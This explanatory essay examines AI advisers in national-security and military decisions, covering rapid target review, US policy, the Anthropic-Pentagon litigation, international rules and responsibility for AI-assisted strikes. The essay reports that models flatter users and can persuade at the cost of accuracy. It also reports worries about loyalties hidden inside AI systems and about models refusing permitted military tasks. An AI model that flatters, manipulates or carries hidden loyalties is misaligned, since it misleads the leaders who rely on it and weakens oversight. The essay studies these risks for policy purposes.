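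Faster staff work could give leaders more time to think. If a leader must decide within four hours and her staff need three to prepare a briefing, she has one hour left. If AI cuts preparation to one hour, she has three. But according to another article in War on the Rocks, institutions that value speed and apparent certainty will use AI in ways that narrow the options before a commander realises there was a choice.

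*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) also discusses groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too easily. An AI adviser could raise an objection that officials are afraid to voice. It could also end the debate early if everyone assumes its advice is better than their own judgment.

### Flattery and persuasion

Officials are often tempted to tell powerful people what they want to hear, and language models have a similar tendency. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Later that year Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.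 They also rated its answers as better. The conflicts were between friends or relatives, but a similar effect on a president in a dispute with another country would be dangerous.

Flattery also makes approval less informative. Suppose half of a leader's plans are good. If a frank adviser approves 80 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones, a plan it approves has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If a flattering adviser approves 95 per cent of the good plans and 80 per cent of the bad ones, the chance is only 54 per cent. A leader who mistakes the flatterer for a frank adviser will be far too confident in the plans it approves.

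A leader's staff can test whether the AI favors her plan because it is hers. They can describe the plan as someone else's, or as the opponent's, and see whether the advice changes. It also helps if whoever writes the question doesn't reveal which answer the leader prefers.

An AI adviser might instead push a leader towards a view she didn't start with. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

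National leaders may be harder to persuade than the public because they have their own experts and strong views, and are used to people trying to influence them. But an AI adviser could talk to a leader alone at any hour and learn from every conversation which arguments persuade her, without the rival advisers a human aide would face.

### Leaders who already use AI

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI services, including ChatGPT, to get a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether his government should consider the opposite view. After criticism, his spokesman said Kristersson didn't enter sensitive information. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses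 were slow to adopt AI.

Asking a chatbot for the opposite view, as Kristersson did, is sensible. But even harmless questions can show the company that runs the service, or a spy who gains access to it, what a prime minister is worried about. The public record probably understates how much leaders use AI, since few would volunteer that they had consulted a chatbot about a war.

In *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, de Waal tried to find out what an AI system would have advised before the 2026 war. He checked that all its sources were from 26 February or earlier, two days before the attack. He leaves readers to judge whether they would prefer such advice to the current arrangement. His account is a single anecdote, and he already knew how the war had started, which could have influenced his questions.

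In 2024, the political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller edited a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war. They distinguish systems that advise leaders from automated defences that could start a conflict by themselves, for example by answering a cyberattack before anyone has approved a response. According to ANU's later report on the subject, AI could detect threats that people miss and respond much faster, but automation bias could erode leaders' expertise.

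Erskine has also argued that leaders may feel less responsible for a war if a machine seems to share the decision, and may therefore show less restraint. A leader who believes that the system has "decided" on war might examine the reasons less carefully. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it in people who make such decisions.

### Who controls the best adviser

A leader who wants to start an unjustified war or ignore an election normally needs many people to cooperate. Analysts must write assessments and officers must draft plans, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. AI could reduce the number of people the leader needs. If it lets a targeting cell of 20 people do the work of 2,000, the gain in efficiency also means 1,980 fewer people who might refuse.

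*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer or intruder builds into a system, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. The argument is mostly about future systems that could replace large numbers of officials and soldiers.

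A government's exclusive access to the best AI models and secret data could weaken democratic control. In October 2002 the US Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq after receiving a secret intelligence estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The estimate was wrong, and most members had no independent way to check it. A future government could tell its parliament that an attack is necessary, citing the best available model's analysis of secret data. Members wouldn't know how officials had worded the question, how many times they had asked it, or what the other answers were.

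Leaders already have an advantage over legislators because they control secret intelligence, and AI would add to it. But AI could reduce the imbalance if legislators had equally good models, since a small committee staff could then examine far more evidence than it can today. Legislators would still need the data and the full record of leaders' questions to the AI and its answers, which the government has reason to withhold when its case for war is weak.

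## Rules, responsibility and accountability

Most military rules on AI cover weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Decision-support systems mostly fall outside these rules because a person remains formally in charge. Suppose image-recognition software mislabels a truck as a rocket launcher, and the resulting strike kills the driver. If the software is in a drone that attacks without human approval, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in most cases requires senior officials to approve the weapon before development and again before use. If the same software adds the truck to a target list and an officer approves the strike, the directive requires no such review.

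The general laws of war apply in both cases. They require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Legal experts told Lyngaas that these laws make commanders responsible for lethal decisions but do not explicitly limit where commanders may use AI in reaching those decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and AI does not, but the value of that assurance depends on what the humans have time to do.

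### A reviewer with 90 seconds

Suppose an officer reviews 40 recommended targets an hour, or one every 90 seconds. Her screen shows a label, an image, a confidence level and a suggested weapon.

An operator has meaningful human control over a strike only if she has the information, time and power to reject it. If she has 90 seconds to review each target, that is probably enough when the image shows a tank in an empty field. When it shows a building labelled "barracks", she would need a recent image from another source or a call to the analyst, and she has time for neither. She can press "reject", but if each rejection requires a ten-minute explanation, six or seven other targets pile up while she writes it. So she has meaningful control over the strike on the tank but not the one on the building.

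The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter version in 2018. A system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. If nobody has told the officer when the software tends to be wrong, she may well fail this second test even for the tank.

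Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, the Pentagon treats "appropriate" as a flexible term and requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Even if the directive covered the officer's software, her commander could argue that he exercised the necessary judgement a week earlier, when he decided which kinds of target could go on the list.

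He would sometimes be right, because a ship's crew under missile attack can't approve each shot, and the important human decision is to switch the defences on. But a standard flexible enough for the ship would also permit a decision about the barracks in 90 seconds, or even in nine. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, though its supporters haven't agreed on how many seconds are enough either. An army could avoid relying on either vague word by planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many the officer approves. If she approves 45 of 50, she isn't exercising much control or judgement.

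Human approval was also the subject of a hearing on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that can't pass legislation. Witnesses warned that approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), mentions decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. It lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so nobody was there to defend the current arrangements.

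### American policy

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 directs its offices to field leading AI models within 30 days of their release and to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. It argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute (Kane and Chaudhry).

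President Trump extended this approach on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The new memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update could radically change American policy on AI in war, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

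The memorandum's accountability pillar makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights and privacy of Americans. It doesn't mention mistaken strikes on foreign civilians. The laws of war still apply to those strikes, but the memorandum adds no rule on who is accountable for a strike that followed an AI recommendation.

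Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum gives the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard testing methods. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, but doesn't require either to be in place before systems are fielded. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore only partly right to object that the memorandum names no office to ensure assurance and directs no money to it. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

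The case for fielding AI quickly is serious. An army that decides faster can act before its enemy reacts, and Trump's memorandum claims that rivals are fielding AI with little regard for human oversight. Slow approval also keeps soldiers on old models, which may make more mistakes than new ones. Even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. But they add that officers learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has identified where it fails, so fielding it quickly gains little.

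The best length of testing depends on how good the new model is likely to be and how bad a hidden fault would be. Suppose a staff's current model leads to 10 wrongful strikes a month. A new one would probably reduce this to 6, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would raise it to 30. If testing always finds the fault, and the staff then keeps the old model, the expected totals over a year are:

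| Policy | Expected wrongful strikes in a year |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 120 |
| Field the new model at once | 101 |
| Test for one month, then decide | 80 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 98 |

In this example, testing the model for a month before fielding it works best. Six months of testing is hardly better than none, and fielding the model untested is better than never fielding it. The numbers are invented and assume that nobody notices the fault during a year of use, but the example shows why supporters of speed and supporters of assurance can both be partly right.

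The Pentagon also needs people who can find out what its strikes do to civilians. It had cut most of these jobs before the war with Iran. Its inspector general reviewed this work in May 2026, but an inspector general can only recommend changes, not restore the jobs or halt a campaign that goes ahead without them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In January 2026 it asked to use Claude without restrictions for "all lawful purposes", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either.

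If neither side wanted these uses, the dispute was mainly about who had the right to rule them out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit, since the government can legally buy detailed data on Americans and AI could combine it into profiles of almost anyone. He said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's department replied, in effect, that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military can carry out.

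On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon barred contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, American forces used Claude in the war with Iran.

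Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim" and found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

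On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

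Her distinction matters for safety. A supplier who hides a restriction in a model could endanger an operation, because officers would discover it only when the model refused a request. If the supplier discloses the restriction before signing, the military can plan around it or buy something else. The majority's best answer is that an AI company can change its model later, and that a model may misapply even a disclosed rule and refuse a permitted request in the middle of a battle.

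On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before doing the required review. They also warned that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

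Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But those three cases don't show how often the court declines to rehear such rulings. The Pentagon's ban stands unless the full court intervenes.

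The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the restrictions differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Such terms would rule out far more than the two uses Anthropic says it objected to.

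### Who should set the limits

A vendor knows the most about where its model fails, so its warnings about reliability should be taken seriously. It has much less right to decide what a country's armed forces may do, because nobody elected it and its customers' interests may differ from the public's. Its refusal also has little effect once the military can buy from other companies. By May 2026, the Pentagon allowed leading models from eight companies on its most secret networks, up from one, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

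A defence ministry knows its missions and answers for the results. But it would be judging its own conduct while under pressure to move fast, and it can change an internal directive without a vote. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends. That is reasonable during an operation, but it leaves fewer people outside the government who can stop misuse.

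Legislatures have the best claim to set the outer limits on AI use, because voters can remove their members and a law is hard to change in secret. But they are slow and depend on the ministry for information. A contract that permits "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and Congress has put few explicit limits on AI in targeting, which is partly why a vendor's contract terms became so important.

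A sensible division of responsibility would have legislators ban certain uses and set minimum standards of review, the ministry turn these into procedures, and vendors disclose in advance what their models can't do reliably. Vendors should be as free as other companies to refuse a contract, without the government treating the refusal as sabotage. The remaining difficulty is secrecy, because legislators can't enforce a limit on targeting software if they never see how officers use it.

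### Nuclear weapons and international rules

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use them. The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers informing the decision and carrying it out. An AI system that misreads radar data, for example, could mislead a president who still makes the decision.

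An American law passed in December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A framework issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum also barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing or executing such orders. Trump's memorandum rescinds Biden's "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The replacement guidance includes a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether the annex keeps the ban.

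In December 2025 most members of the United Nations General Assembly voted for a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

States have also made non-binding declarations at the REAIM summits, which cover all military uses of AI, not just weapons. About 60 countries endorsed principles for the use of military AI at Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. A non-binding American-led declaration from 2023 addresses the problem of the 90-second reviewer more directly, because its measures include training personnel in ways that reduce automation bias.

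The main talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

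States agreed on a two-year mandate for government experts to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regrets a missed opportunity. Both reactions make sense, since after more than ten years of talks, states have agreed to draft an instrument but have not yet agreed to be bound by it. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines, though the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

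Even a strong treaty might not affect decision-support systems. If it banned weapons that attack without human approval, a state could comply by having an officer approve each target in 90 seconds.

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI, with another exchange planned by November, and that the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help if one side's software mistook a military exercise for an attack, but only if officials used it before responding.

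### Civilian and corporate decisions

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), override its output and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

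Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since an officer can have it and still have only 90 seconds to decide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight they require. He adds that the policies can make matters worse by making flawed systems appear safe. He would require agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system.

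The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In July 2026, the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most corporate strategy isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 generally doesn't cover software that advises a bank to buy a rival, though it does cover software the bank uses to reject loan applications.

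Company law matters more for such decisions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, courts rarely second-guess a business decision if directors informed themselves properly and acted in good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute presentation and hadn't read the agreement. The price was well above the market price, but the court objected to how the directors had reached the decision.

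A board that accepted a chatbot's advice on a merger after 20 minutes would run a similar risk. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and carefully chosen experts, but it describes these experts as persons, so a language model probably does not count. Directors are safer if a qualified person has tested the system and can explain its assumptions. Soon after the *Van Gorkom* ruling, Delaware also allowed companies to shield directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. Many have done so, and the threat of a lawsuit may therefore not make directors much more careful.

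If AI systems eventually come to reliably forecast better than managers, shareholders may argue that a board was careless not to consult one. But directors would still have to judge the advice themselves. Kazakhstan's wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board, but a Delaware company couldn't, because Delaware requires every director to be a natural person.

### The responsibility gap

If the 90-second officer approves a strike on a school, her commander may blame her, she may blame the software, and its supplier may blame the data. Some philosophers argue that nobody would then be responsible. Andreas Matthias set out the "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline, it runs:

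1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. When an opaque system that learns causes a harm, sometimes none of its makers or users could foresee or control it.
3. The system itself can't be responsible, because it can't deserve blame or suffer punishment.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harms that such systems cause.
5. It is wrong to wage war in a way that leaves nobody responsible for killings.
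6. So armed forces shouldn't use such systems to decide whom to kill.

Critics reply that people can be responsible without foreseeing the particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but he knows he is taking an unjustified risk. A commander who gives reviewers 90 seconds per target likewise knows that some errors will get through. This reply works well for risks that a commander knows about or should have investigated, but less well for a fault that nobody could reasonably have found, like the weakness KataGo's users missed for years.

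It is also rare for nobody to have had any control. With decision support, many people each have a little control. One chooses the software, another maintains the database, a third sets the pace and a fourth approves the target. Each can honestly claim that their contribution was too small to cause the harm. Large organisations had this problem of divided responsibility long before AI, and they can reduce it by deciding in advance who answers for each part.

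Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, and so protects the organisation and the technology. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with 90 seconds to decide is in this position. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", so it would be unfair to hold only the operator responsible.

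Few people claim that today's AI systems can deserve punishment. But a state or company can be responsible even if no individual is. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation for an unlawful strike, whether or not a court convicts anyone. That may satisfy the need to hold someone responsible, though a victim's family may reasonably want more than compensation.

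The claim that war is wrong whenever some killings leave no individual to blame is also doubtful, because honest mistakes already cause such killings. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If such cases were enough to rule out a method of fighting, they would rule out most wars fought without AI. Defenders of the argument can answer that AI could make these cases much more common, because following the software's advice will often look like a reasonable mistake.

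Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. That is a better test than whether a person approved the strike. The argument for a responsibility gap is a good reason to name the people responsible for AI-assisted decisions beforehand, and to give them enough time and authority that they can fairly be held responsible. It doesn't show that nobody can be responsible for such decisions.

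### Proposed requirements

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) recommends limiting each system to uses that suit it, training its operators and guarding against poor data and automation bias. It supports using AI for military decisions on those terms. Other proposals are more specific, and the evidence for them varies.

The best-supported proposal is to test the whole human-AI team before fielding a system, because teams often did worse than the AI alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. The test should run at the pace officers would face in war. If 100 of 500 recommendations contained errors, the test could estimate the share of errors that officers catch to within about 10 percentage points. Ten officers could divide the 500 recommendations among themselves and, at 90 seconds each, finish in 75 minutes. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves time for the test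 if staff have prepared realistic cases in advance. The test would find common failures but would probably miss a disastrous one that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

Logs would help investigators work out who or what caused an error. They could record the model's version, the question it was given, the age of each source, the recommendation, how long the officer looked at it and whether she changed it. After the Minab strike, a log like this could have shown how the school got onto the target list. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk civilian systems to keep logs. Logs don't prevent errors by themselves, and they help the public only if someone outside the chain of command can read them.

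A minimum review time would stop commanders from setting an impossible pace. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 25 hours of work at 90 seconds each and 167 hours at ten minutes each. On eight-hour shifts, the longer review would need about 21 people instead of 3, which a large military can provide. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that giving people more time on cases where the AI was unsure helped them move away from its wrong suggestions. But that experiment didn't involve soldiers, and an officer with nothing new to look at may spend the extra minutes waiting. The rule would also need an exception for immediate self-defence.

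Officers also need the power to refuse to approve a strike. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but a strike on a doubtful target rarely looks clearly unlawful after a 90-second review. A stronger rule would suspend the strike whenever the reviewing officer objected, until someone with a separate source of information had checked it. It would also protect officers from punishment for honest objections. There is little direct evidence on how well this works with AI, but refusal rates would at least help show whether officers are catching errors. If software is wrong 1 per cent of the time and an officer approves 1,000 recommendations without a refusal, she has probably approved about ten errors.

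Aviation is the model for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and regulators usually don't penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. Flying has become much safer since then, though better aircraft and training also contributed. A military version could collect near misses, such as a wrong target that someone caught in time. These are far more common than disasters, so there is more to learn from them. But armed forces would want to classify most of the reports, and unless legislators could see them, the commanders who set the pace of operations would also decide what anyone learned from the mistakes.
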